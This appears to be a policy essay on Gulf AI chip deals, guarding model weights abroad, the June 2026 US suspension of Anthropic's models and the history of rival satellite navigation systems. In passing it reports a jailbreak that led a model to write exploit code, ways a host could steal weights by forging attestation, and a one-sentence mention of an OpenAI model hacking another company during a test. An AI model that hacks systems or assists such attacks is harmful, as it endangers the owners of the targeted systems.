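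They still covered only a small part of what the hosts planned. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 35,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus's power. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, Humain, backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, talked of installing about 600,000 Nvidia chips, and its first customer was to be Elon Musk's xAI, at a site of roughly 500 megawatts. Humain's allocation was about 6% of those 600,000 chips. A host in this position can pay for land, buildings and power stations, but it has to stay on good terms with the US government to get the chips.

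### Late 2026

The July rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country into an export-control group with close American allies. The UAE's defence ministry can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence, but state-owned companies can't unless the Commerce Department approves them by name. The eight American companies, which do not include Anthropic, are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

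G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Export-control experts said they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

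Some critics also thought the July rule too generous. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about its risks to national security. She objected after the department promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm that had used a digital currency linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion deal. A later administration might treat the rule as a favour and undo it, and the host has no treaty to prevent this.

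The UAE had received its first batch of advanced Nvidia chips under the partnership by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy expected 500 megawatts of the campus to start running that year. But in October, builders were still finishing the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. An executive at a state AI company told the newspaper that work there had never stopped during the war between the United States and Iran.

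In March, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, damaging two of its zones (separate groups of data centres) in the UAE. In September the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of those zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Placing the machines closer to the recipient had exposed them to attack by the recipient's enemies, whereas an API served from Virginia would have kept running.

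### The terms

Neither the companies nor the governments have published the whole set of conditions, but official statements and press reports show most of the outline.

| Subject | Known terms in the Gulf |
|---|---|
| Ownership and operation | American companies operate the campus data centres; G42 builds the campus and can also own chips |
| Users | Large American cloud companies and approved providers, which must check their customers |
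| Chinese equipment | G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware |
| Reporting | G42's and Humain's 2025 approvals required security measures and reports to the Commerce Department |
| Investment | The UAE must match its AI spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure |
| Model weights | No published rule on where companies may store them |

The security and reporting conditions come from the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which gives no details about them. The investment term comes from *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls. The bureau keeps an officer in the UAE.

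G42 has offered more monitoring than these terms are known to require. It is testing the Common Operating Picture, a system that would let American officials see in real time who is using its chips. The UAE Embassy says the system tracks every token and every job cryptographically. An American under secretary of state praised it as voluntary and "incredibly positive". But both governments want the partnership to succeed, and neither has published an independent test of the system. The system is meant to identify users, so it might not reveal that an approved user was copying a model's answers. It would also give the United States much of the information about accounts and timing that a rival would want to hide.

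It isn't clear how many of the licence conditions still apply after July, because the new rule lets G42 buy chips without a licence. The rule keeps general bans on dangerous users and uses, but it does not list the security measures G42's data centres must have. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, expects the change to strengthen AI security. The April deadline gives his company a good reason to maintain its standards until then.

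### Guarding weights in another country

In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A machine needs a model's weights to answer requests, so taken literally, this means that copies of those companies' weights were already on Emirati soil, at least while the models ran. Microsoft did not say which versions it served or how it protected them.

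Smith had been more cautious in 2024, when he described the export of weights as a possible second phase of the G42 deal and gave no timeline. He said nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was using them, and promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside the data centre for the chips and weights, with tight limits on who could enter. No American rule restricted the export of models at the time, but the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that Washington now claims the power to restrict it.

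Weights on a disk are fairly easy to protect. The provider can encrypt the disk and keep the key in its own country, so a stolen disk would be useless. Each time the machine in the recipient's country starts, it must fetch the key from the provider's server, which releases it only if remote attestation shows that the right software is running.

The weights are vulnerable while the model is running, because the chip has to work with them decrypted. Confidential computing protects them during this time, but a host that extracted a signing key with an attack like TEE.fail could forge an attestation. The provider's server might then send the decryption key to a machine the host controls. Such an attack requires physical access to the hardware, so walls and guards matter, but the host controls the land around the data centre. It decides who gets a visa to work at the site, and its firefighters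 would enter the building after a drone strike.

The provider can do more to stop theft over the network. Suppose the site serves 10,000 officials who each send 50 requests a day, and each answer has 500 tokens of about four bytes. The answers come to 1 gigabyte a day. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. If the provider capped outgoing traffic at 2 gigabytes a day, a hacker who disguised the weights as ordinary answers would need 1,000 days to get them all out, and by then the model would be nearly three years old. A site that produced video or served millions of people would need a much higher cap, which would give less protection.

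A national service could be safer if it were small and limited to routine uses. But a cap on traffic would not stop someone inside the data centre who had learned to read the servers' memory directly.

### What changes when the machines move

A state that hosts the data centre gains control of the site's electricity, land and much of its workforce. It can close the site within minutes, and its officials' requests to the model no longer have to leave the country. An American operator would still have to obey American courts, so the host gets less privacy than it might expect from a site on its own soil.

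Closing the site could hurt the provider as well. The Abu Dhabi campus is supposed to serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area with nearly half the world's population. If the UAE cut the power, American cloud companies would have to explain the failure to customers in many other countries. A recipient that hosts machines only for its own ministries lacks this leverage over the provider.

The provider keeps control of the keys, software updates, licences and spare parts, but it would not feel equally strong with each of them in a dispute:

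- **Keys** work almost at once, if the machines must regularly ask the provider's server for permission to go on running.
- **New models** matter over months. A host that stopped getting them would keep the old one until open-weight models caught up with it.
- **Spare parts** are slow. If 5% of chips failed each year and no replacements arrived, a site with 35,000 chips would still have about 30,000 after three years.

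*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) distinguishes the kinds of AI sovereignty that most states could achieve, such as control over where a model runs and who handles the data, from the ability to train frontier models, which few could afford. Hosting a foreign company's closed model gives a state only part of even the more achievable kind. The paper notes that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when the American order forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. The published Gulf terms contain nothing that would have helped a customer whose copy ran in Abu Dhabi.

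If the provider erases the weights, the host still has the chips, which can run an open-weight model. The history of oil suggests that a host may eventually seize them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares foreign-built AI sites with the concessions that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. Producing states later nationalised much of the industry. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the two cases differ greatly, since the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies come to sell one. Seized chips would also lose value faster than a seized oilfield, but a state short of computing power might still want them.

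### Data embassies

Governments have tried to use treaties to settle whose law applies inside a data centre. A data embassy is a set of servers that a state keeps abroad under its own law. Estonia agreed in 2017 to put one in Luxembourg, so that it would still have copies of its most important databases if an invasion or a cyberattack destroyed those at home. Luxembourg's police may not enter the server room without Estonia's consent.

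Gulf states have borrowed the idea of applying foreign law to data held on their soil to attract customers. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that keeps a foreign cloud customer's data under the law of the customer's country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let a foreign government run a data centre in the kingdom under that government's law, if the two states had an agreement. Companies could also run sites under the law of a foreign state that had made such an agreement. The UAE already accepts something similar for travellers, since American border officers enforce American law in Abu Dhabi.

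An AI data centre is a harder case than Estonia's data embassy because it holds the secrets of two states. The provider would want its law to protect the weights and the recipient would want its own to protect the requests, but both sit in the same chip's memory at the same time. A treaty could bar each state's courts from ordering the release of what belongs to the other. If it only kept the recipient's police out, the CLOUD Act would leave the recipient's requests exposed to American courts.

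Immunity also depends on the host's willingness to respect it. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow because Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure. The embassy's legal protection did not prevent this, because the Soviets supplied both the builders and the concrete. A provider that let a rival build the shell of its data centre would face the same risk.

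### Which terms a rival could accept

The 2024 licence could not be reused in China as written, because it bars anyone who is physically there. A new licence would have to admit some Chinese users and exclude others, and vetting them would be difficult because their own government issues their identity documents. Washington could hardly ask China to remove Huawei equipment from its networks, though it might keep such equipment out of one building. Beijing also would not let its leading AI company become American to keep a chip licence.

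It would also be hard for an American company to operate the data centre in China. Chinese companies have long operated the Chinese versions of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. If a Chinese company ran the machines that held the weights, the provider would be giving physical access to the people it most wanted to keep out.

The chips are an even more basic obstacle, because local hosting would put hardware in China that American export controls are meant to keep out. If the agreement failed, the provider could erase the weights, but the host could keep the hardware and run its own models on it. The provider could limit the loss by keeping the site small. If the 10,000 officials sent all their requests in an eight-hour day, the site would have to generate about 8,700 tokens a second, which a few racks of current chips could probably manage. A service for a whole economy would need far more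 chips. The API avoids the problem because it doesn't require sending any chips to China.

Some of the Gulf terms would be easier to apply to a rival state. The provider could start with a small site and an older model and expand only if the record was good, as happened with Microsoft and G42. Arbitration in a third country could also work for disputes between companies, such as unpaid bills or a customer admitted by mistake. It would not deter a government that badly wanted the weights, because they would be worth more to that government than any plausible fine. China might accept real-time reporting on the chips if it covered only one site, but would probably ask for similar reporting on some American data centres in return.

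The Gulf states accepted heavier terms because they had sided with the United States. "We are not hedging," the UAE's ambassador says on the embassy's website. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, agreed to use OpenAI's systems to plan oil production and estimate the value of oil still in the ground, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Chinese state oil company seems very unlikely to show an American company the same figures.

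Much of the security that the technical terms appear to provide also comes from the UAE's relationship with the United States. The UAE relies on American security commitments and hosts American bases, so an Emirati official who helped someone steal model weights would endanger that protection as well as the supply of chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why it had relaxed the rules in July, it cited the UAE's defence partnership and its support in the operation against Iran, as well as its promise to prevent the misuse of American technology. Even then, it gave G42 less than nine months before the next review. China has no American protection to lose, so a provider that put its weights there would have to depend on the security measures alone.

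## How reliance on a foreign model gives its host leverage

The UAE accepted American conditions partly because it could not get the same chips and models elsewhere. Such a supplier has leverage, meaning it can win concessions by threatening to withhold what it supplies. Political scientists have studied how states gain this kind of leverage in finance and communications. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from an AI model within hours.

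### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how ordinary business decisions can give a state this leverage. They describe the world economy as a set of networks of connected nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most connections. A new bank, for example, wants the messaging service that other banks use. Over time a few nodes become hubs, and a user who wants to leave a hub has to persuade many others to leave as well.

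Companies build network hubs to save money, and most are in rich countries, above all the United States. A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also restrict or block others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Britain had such a position before the First World War, when it controlled so much of the world's communications that it planned to use them to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany tried to develop wireless to bypass British undersea cables.

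To use a hub in these ways, a state needs both the hub on its territory and laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner cooperate. The United States had these for monitoring internet traffic, which it did extensively after 2001. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called this "a home game for us." But when Farrell and Newman wrote, Washington had no comparable means of making its internet companies cut other countries off, and several administrations had thought open networks served American interests better. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies together could both monitor other countries and cut them off.

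### How concentrated frontier AI is

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and all 50 top-ranked models come from them. Woodward and Rogoyski take these figures from an index that CNAS published in April 2026. Almost every other state reaches frontier models through APIs and cloud services.

Governments that try to reduce this reliance usually need foreign help. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Britain has strong AI research but no frontier laboratory of its own, since the American company Alphabet owns DeepMind. Britain's main public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

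These figures show how far states depend on others to build AI, but not how much government work would stop if access ended. There seems to be no public estimate of that, and it would be hard to produce one because a tax office whose staff draft letters with a chatbot and one that runs every return through a model would both count as users.

The provider's leverage is also limited because a ministry that changes AI models can still work with other ministries, whichever models they use, whereas a bank that leaves a payment network can no longer reach the banks that stay. The ministry relies on the foreign model because the model is better, the ministry lacks its own chips, or switching would take a lot of work, so the provider's leverage depends on how much worse the substitutes are. This reliance is closer to what Farrell and Newman call bilateral dependence, in which one state needs a good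 from another and has no substitute supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski still apply the theory to AI, but acknowledge that the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models. The order stated that it did not create a mandatory licensing system.

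On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as those abroad.

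The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running. Customers who used the new models through the large cloud platforms also lost access. Automated work that some businesses had built on the models stopped partway through.

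On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

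Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW described. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique that prompted the order in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt notice of significant misuse, and its threat reports before publication. Foreign governments have reason to care about these promises, which let Washington learn more from the service. If a Chinese agency tested the limits of an American model, US officials would probably hear about it.

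### A new power with few rules

The order was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out in the online legal publication Lawfare. The Biden administration had issued a rule in January 2025 that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it before its main requirements took effect. Until June 2026 the government had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. Treating it as one gave the Commerce Department a way to cut off foreign users, which Washington had lacked for the internet.

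The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. A recipient therefore could not look up what would make it lose access. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which models the public can use and which require approval.

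Congress has considered adding to this power. In July, two members, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI model hacked another company during a test, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

China could use a similar power. It has its own export controls and could stop its companies from releasing future models abroad.

### Competing accounts of the reason

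The government did not publish the letter, and the people involved gave different explanations. One account begins with Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in the company's talks with officials before the order, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the government had acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the problem.

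Anthropic called the jailbreak minor. In its own tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. At least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*.

Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had got in. Others suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

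The public evidence fits the jailbreak account better than the others. Fable 5 came back after Anthropic changed its filter, and most of the known conditions concern safeguards and cooperation with officials. The department had export law available, which distinguishes people by nationality. That may be why the order did too, even though a jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner. Officials may also have suspected Chinese access, which would help explain the haste and would fit Lutnick's reference to "diversion risks" (technology reaching the wrong user) in the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

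Whatever the reason, users in allied countries lost a service because of a dispute they had no part in. Washington wanted changes from Anthropic, which it got, and made no demand of the users' governments. The episode shows that the United States can cut foreigners off quickly, but it is weaker evidence that threatening to do so would make another state give way.

### How others reacted

The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use this leverage. Cohere competes with Anthropic and could gain customers from such worries.

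The Washington think tank CEPA wrote that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* said that countries might turn to Chinese AI instead. There is little published evidence of how many customers left, and annoyed customers may stay if the American model is much better.

Allies' reactions can limit how a provider uses its leverage over a rival. Farrell and Newman expected rivals to try to escape American-controlled networks, but thought the networks were in more danger if allies left too, because Western European states were the most able to build alternatives. Europe had already built its own satellite navigation system despite its alliance with Washington. Cutting off a rival for breaking an agreement would probably not alarm allies, but cutting it off over tariffs might, because allies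 have trade disputes with Washington too.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If AI companies install these controls, the next order will be easier to obey, because they could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. That would remove much of the domestic pressure to restore access. An access arrangement would make a cut-off easier still, because the provider would already know which accounts belonged to the recipient and could close them without affecting anyone else.

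### What a threat to withdraw access is worth

A recipient should give in to a threat to cut off service only if losing the service would hurt it more than the concession would. That loss depends on how good the recipient's fallback is and how long it takes to switch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign model is worth 10 a month to a government and the best fallback it could run on its own machines is worth 8. Without preparation, switching takes two months, and the affected work stops during that time.

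| Preparation | Loss from an 18-day cut-off | Loss from a one-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback tested and ready | 1.2 | 24 |
| Fallback available, but two months to switch | 6 | 40 |
| No fallback | 6 | 120 |

With no fallback, the government might give up something it values at 100 to avoid a year without the service, but with a tested fallback it should refuse to give up anything it values at more than 24. The provider also gains less from a threat if the recipient expects the provider to back down within weeks, as Washington did in June.

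CEPA points out that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open-weight model. But a government that relies on one still needs a copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the company recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run it. A government that rented those chips from an American cloud company would still depend on the United States.

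The US government may also try to limit the use of Chinese open-weight models as a fallback. In July it was reportedly considering restrictions on them. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others jointly defended open models in response, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. American restrictions would hardly affect China's access to its own companies' models, but they could put pressure on an ally that had planned to fall back on a Chinese model.

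A second American supplier protects a customer against one company's failure or price rise, but much less against a US government decision. The June order named only one company, so a customer with an OpenAI account could have switched to it, but OpenAI is under the same government and its newest model soon faced restrictions too. Even the US government tries to avoid relying on one AI company. In June, a presidential memorandum told its national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

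A ministry can point its software to another model in minutes, but checking that the new model does the work properly takes much longer. If a ministry had 200 automated procedures and needed five staff days to test each one, a team of 20 would need 50 working days, or ten weeks. In June it would still have been testing when Fable 5 came back. A ministry that had done the tests in advance could have switched the same evening.

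Some analysts doubt that such control can last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that because AI capability keeps changing, people will find a way around any single point of control. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a restriction that eventually fails can still do harm in the meantime. A state that spent a year without the best models while capabilities were growing fast could suffer badly, even if it caught up later.

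### What a cut-off costs the provider

A provider that withdraws access also loses revenue and trust. Anthropic said it had to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Bove notes that the risk of another government-ordered shutdown created uncertainty for the company's plans to sell shares to the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* warned that slow government approvals could hurt investment across the industry, which is based on the expectation that people will adopt AI rapidly.

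These losses fall mainly on companies and their investors, but the government, through the Commerce Department, decides whether to cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski expect growing foreign revenue to make American companies less willing to withdraw their services, but the events of June showed that the government can overrule them.

The revenue from serving a rival government could also be too small to restrain anyone. The 10,000 officials in the earlier example used a billion tokens a day, a tenth of them in answers. At the earlier prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, that would cost about $11,200 a day, or $4.1 million a year. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so losing that revenue would hardly affect it, although a service for China's whole economy would bring in far more.

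The recipient would have more protection if it could retaliate. China, for example, dominates the supply of lithium and other raw materials that manufacturers need, so it could threaten to restrict them if the host cut off its access. Each government would then have to consider what it would lose in a dispute. But a dispute over minerals could also end the AI service, even if the recipient had kept to the terms of its access.

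### Dependence for convenience and for defence

The example above assumed that the fallback was nearly as good as the foreign model. That assumption is reasonable for translation, tutoring and most office work, where an older model gives a slightly worse result or takes a little longer. A government that uses a foreign model for these tasks depends on it for convenience and can limit the damage from a cut-off by preparing a fallback.

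How well a defence works also depends on the attacker's tools. A bank's scanning tool that was excellent last year may miss a flaw that an attacker's newer model finds. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state could lose access to the best models for defence while still facing attackers with nearly equivalent ones. Those attackers could use an open-weight model or an ordinary commercial account.

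| Use | Would a model half a year older be enough? | Main effect of a sudden cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, translation and tutoring | Nearly always | Delay while staff switch |
| Sorting security alerts and choosing which patches to install first | Usually | Slower responses until the fallback is running |
| Finding unknown flaws in important software | Often not | Attackers with better models may find them first |
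| Stopping an attack in progress | Sometimes | The defender may lose the tool when it is most useful |

A joint AISI and CAISI assessment from July, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, shows how large the gap in the third row of the table can be. The agencies gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. On average, the most capable closed models turned about 20 of the flaws into exploits that let them run any code they chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, which took 32 steps to gain full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

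The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. A recipient using the models with safeguards on would get less capability from them, so it would lose less if the host cut off access. The full gap would matter more if the agreement gave the recipient's security teams a less restricted model such as Mythos.

If the fallback in the earlier example were worth only 3 a month for this kind of work, a state would lose 84 in a one-year cut-off if it had prepared and 90 if it had not. Preparation would reduce the loss by 7%, compared with 40% for office work. The provider would therefore keep most of its leverage over a state that used its model for advanced cyber defence, even if that state had tested a fallback.

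For now, few states depend on a frontier model to this extent. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a defender can fix without a frontier model. But defenders' need for one could grow quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier.

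Monitoring can also make a cutoff more damaging. A provider that can read the recipient's requests may know which systems the recipient is worried about and when it is under attack, and could withdraw the service at the worst moment. If the provider cut off the bank that found 1,000 flaws and could repair 100 a month, then after three months of repairs 700 flaws would remain, and someone on the provider's side might know where they were. The bank could keep repairing them from its own copy of the list, but it would have less help if an attacker got in.

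A cautious rival would probably use the service for office work with a fallback ready, and would not rely on it for defence. The provider would then have little leverage and less protection against theft, because the prospect of losing access both makes a recipient give in to threats and deters it from stealing the weights. In the earlier illustration, a rival with access worth 40 put 26 at risk by attempting a theft worth 25. If a fallback could supply 80% of the service's value, the rival would put only 5.2 at risk, and theft would again be worthwhile.

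## Why states built their own satellite navigation

A state that doesn't want to depend on a foreign service can build its own, even when the foreign one is better and costs nothing. Several states have built alternatives to the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of American military satellites whose public signal anyone can use for free. The United States launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 and had worldwide coverage by 1995. China, the European Union and India then each spent years building their own systems. Russia already had one, whose first satellite went up in 1982.

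### A free signal with a deliberate error

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive, and therefore how far away the satellite is. It needs four satellites because it has to calculate its position in three dimensions and correct its own cheap clock.

Until May 2000 the US government deliberately made the public GPS signal less accurate, a policy called selective availability. The satellites broadcast slightly wrong times for when they sent the signal, as Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability* explains. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an error of 300 billionths of a second makes a satellite seem 90 metres nearer or farther than it is. The government promised only that positions would be within 100 metres 95% of the time.

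American forces used a separate, encrypted signal. Its designers had expected it to be accurate to 10 metres and the public signal to 100, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), but the public signal could be much more accurate than that. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a US government page, reports that 95% of the positions recorded at a station in Kentucky on 1 May 2000 fell within a radius of 45.0 metres. Two days later, with the deliberate error gone, 95% fell within 6.3 metres. The station had better equipment than ordinary users, for whom the official figure was 10 to 20 metres.

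Some users had already found a way to correct the error. A ground station at a precisely known location can compare that location with its GPS reading and broadcast the correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations to help ships correct the error that another part of the government had added.

The US government could not limit selective availability to one region, according to its own account in *Selective Availability*. Since 2000 the military has instead worked on ways to deny GPS to an enemy locally. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. That decision protects foreign users better than a promise would, because no later president can order those satellites to add the error. But it does not stop American forces from jamming the public signal in a war zone.

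### What happened in 1996 and 1999

The usual explanation for China's BeiDou system is a humiliation during the Taiwan Strait crisis of March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* (Chan, South China Morning Post, 2009) quotes the source of this account, an unnamed retired senior military official. He said the first missile hit its target, but the army then lost track of the second and third. The army blamed an unexpected disruption to GPS.

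Retellings of the incident differ. *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson 2017), a report for a US congressional commission, calls the official a general, while Swarajya's *GPS gave America an edge* calls him a colonel. The Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou and Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* mentions one lost missile instead of two. Selective availability can't explain the loss, because it was on all the time and the first missile landed accurately. If the Americans caused the loss, they must have interfered in some other way, but a malfunction is also possible.

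The crisis also came too late to have started the project. The scientist Chen Fangyun proposed finding positions with two satellites in 1983, according to *The Hot Zone* (2009) in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. The government approved a project based on his idea in 1986 and gave BeiDou the go-ahead in January 1994. The Jamestown Foundation points to an incident in 1993, before the crisis but still seven years after the first approval, when Washington suspected a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons materials to Iran. The ship was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days, and China alleged that the United States had jammed its GPS.

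The 1996 crisis may still have influenced China's later decision to build a global system. The first BeiDou satellites covered only China and the area around it. Chinese engineers began studying a system more like GPS in 1999 and started building it in 2004, according to a workshop report from the US National Academies. Those dates fit the official's claim that the humiliation made the army decide on a global system, but his claim is most of the evidence for the crisis's influence.

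The evidence for the Indian story is weaker. When Pakistani troops occupied positions in the Kargil mountains in 1999, the United States refused India's request for GPS data on the region, according to Brown Pundits' *Kargil War* (2014) and many other accounts. ThePrint, an Indian news site, says India wanted the enemy's locations. GPS could not have supplied them, because a receiver calculates only its own position and the satellites don't observe the ground. India may have asked for something else, such as the military signal or satellite photographs. Drishti IAS, a site for civil service candidates, says Washington used selective availability to degrade accuracy for the Indian military, but that would have degraded it for everyone else too.

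Lele (2016), writing for an Indian defence think tank, found no official information in open sources about any American refusal to give India GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war. The blog Sahaas (2025) says Indian pilots flew missions over Kargil with hand-held GPS receivers. Lele dates the development of India's own system, NavIC, from around 2010, while Sahaas says the government approved it in 2006. Both dates are at least seven years after the war.

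The United States may well have secretly refused GPS access to either government. But even if it had behaved perfectly as a provider, both governments would have had reason enough to build a substitute, because it clearly could deny them GPS in a war.

### Europe's case for Galileo

Europe built its own system, Galileo, without any reported refusal of access to GPS. The EU decided on it in 1998, according to an American fact sheet reprinted in Times Higher Education's *U.S.-EU Summit*. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported that France's president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects. Galileo was then expected to cost €3.4 billion.

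On 7 December 2001, six European countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing €450 million for development, according to Dombey (2001) in the Financial Times.

A few days earlier, Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, had written to several EU defence ministers about "security ramifications for future NATO operations", according to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). The European Commission noticed that the letters arrived just before ministers met to discuss funding. It called them an "unjustified US action on frequencies" in a note reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*.

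The dispute had a technical basis. Europe planned to broadcast Galileo's restricted government signal on frequencies that overlapped those of the new American military code. If an enemy gained access to the European signal, American forces could not jam it without jamming their own. A US embassy cable from July 2003, published by the news site Scoop, shows that the two sides were still arguing about the overlap.

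The two sides settled in June 2004. Europe got its independent system but agreed to keep its restricted signal clear of the American code, so the United States could still jam the European system. Both promised to make the two systems work together for civilian users. They also agreed to consult each other before requiring anyone to use a particular civil system, and not to discriminate in trade, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*. The agreement did not enter into force until December 2011, as the Irish Treaty Series' *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and Use of Galileo and GPS* (2012) records.

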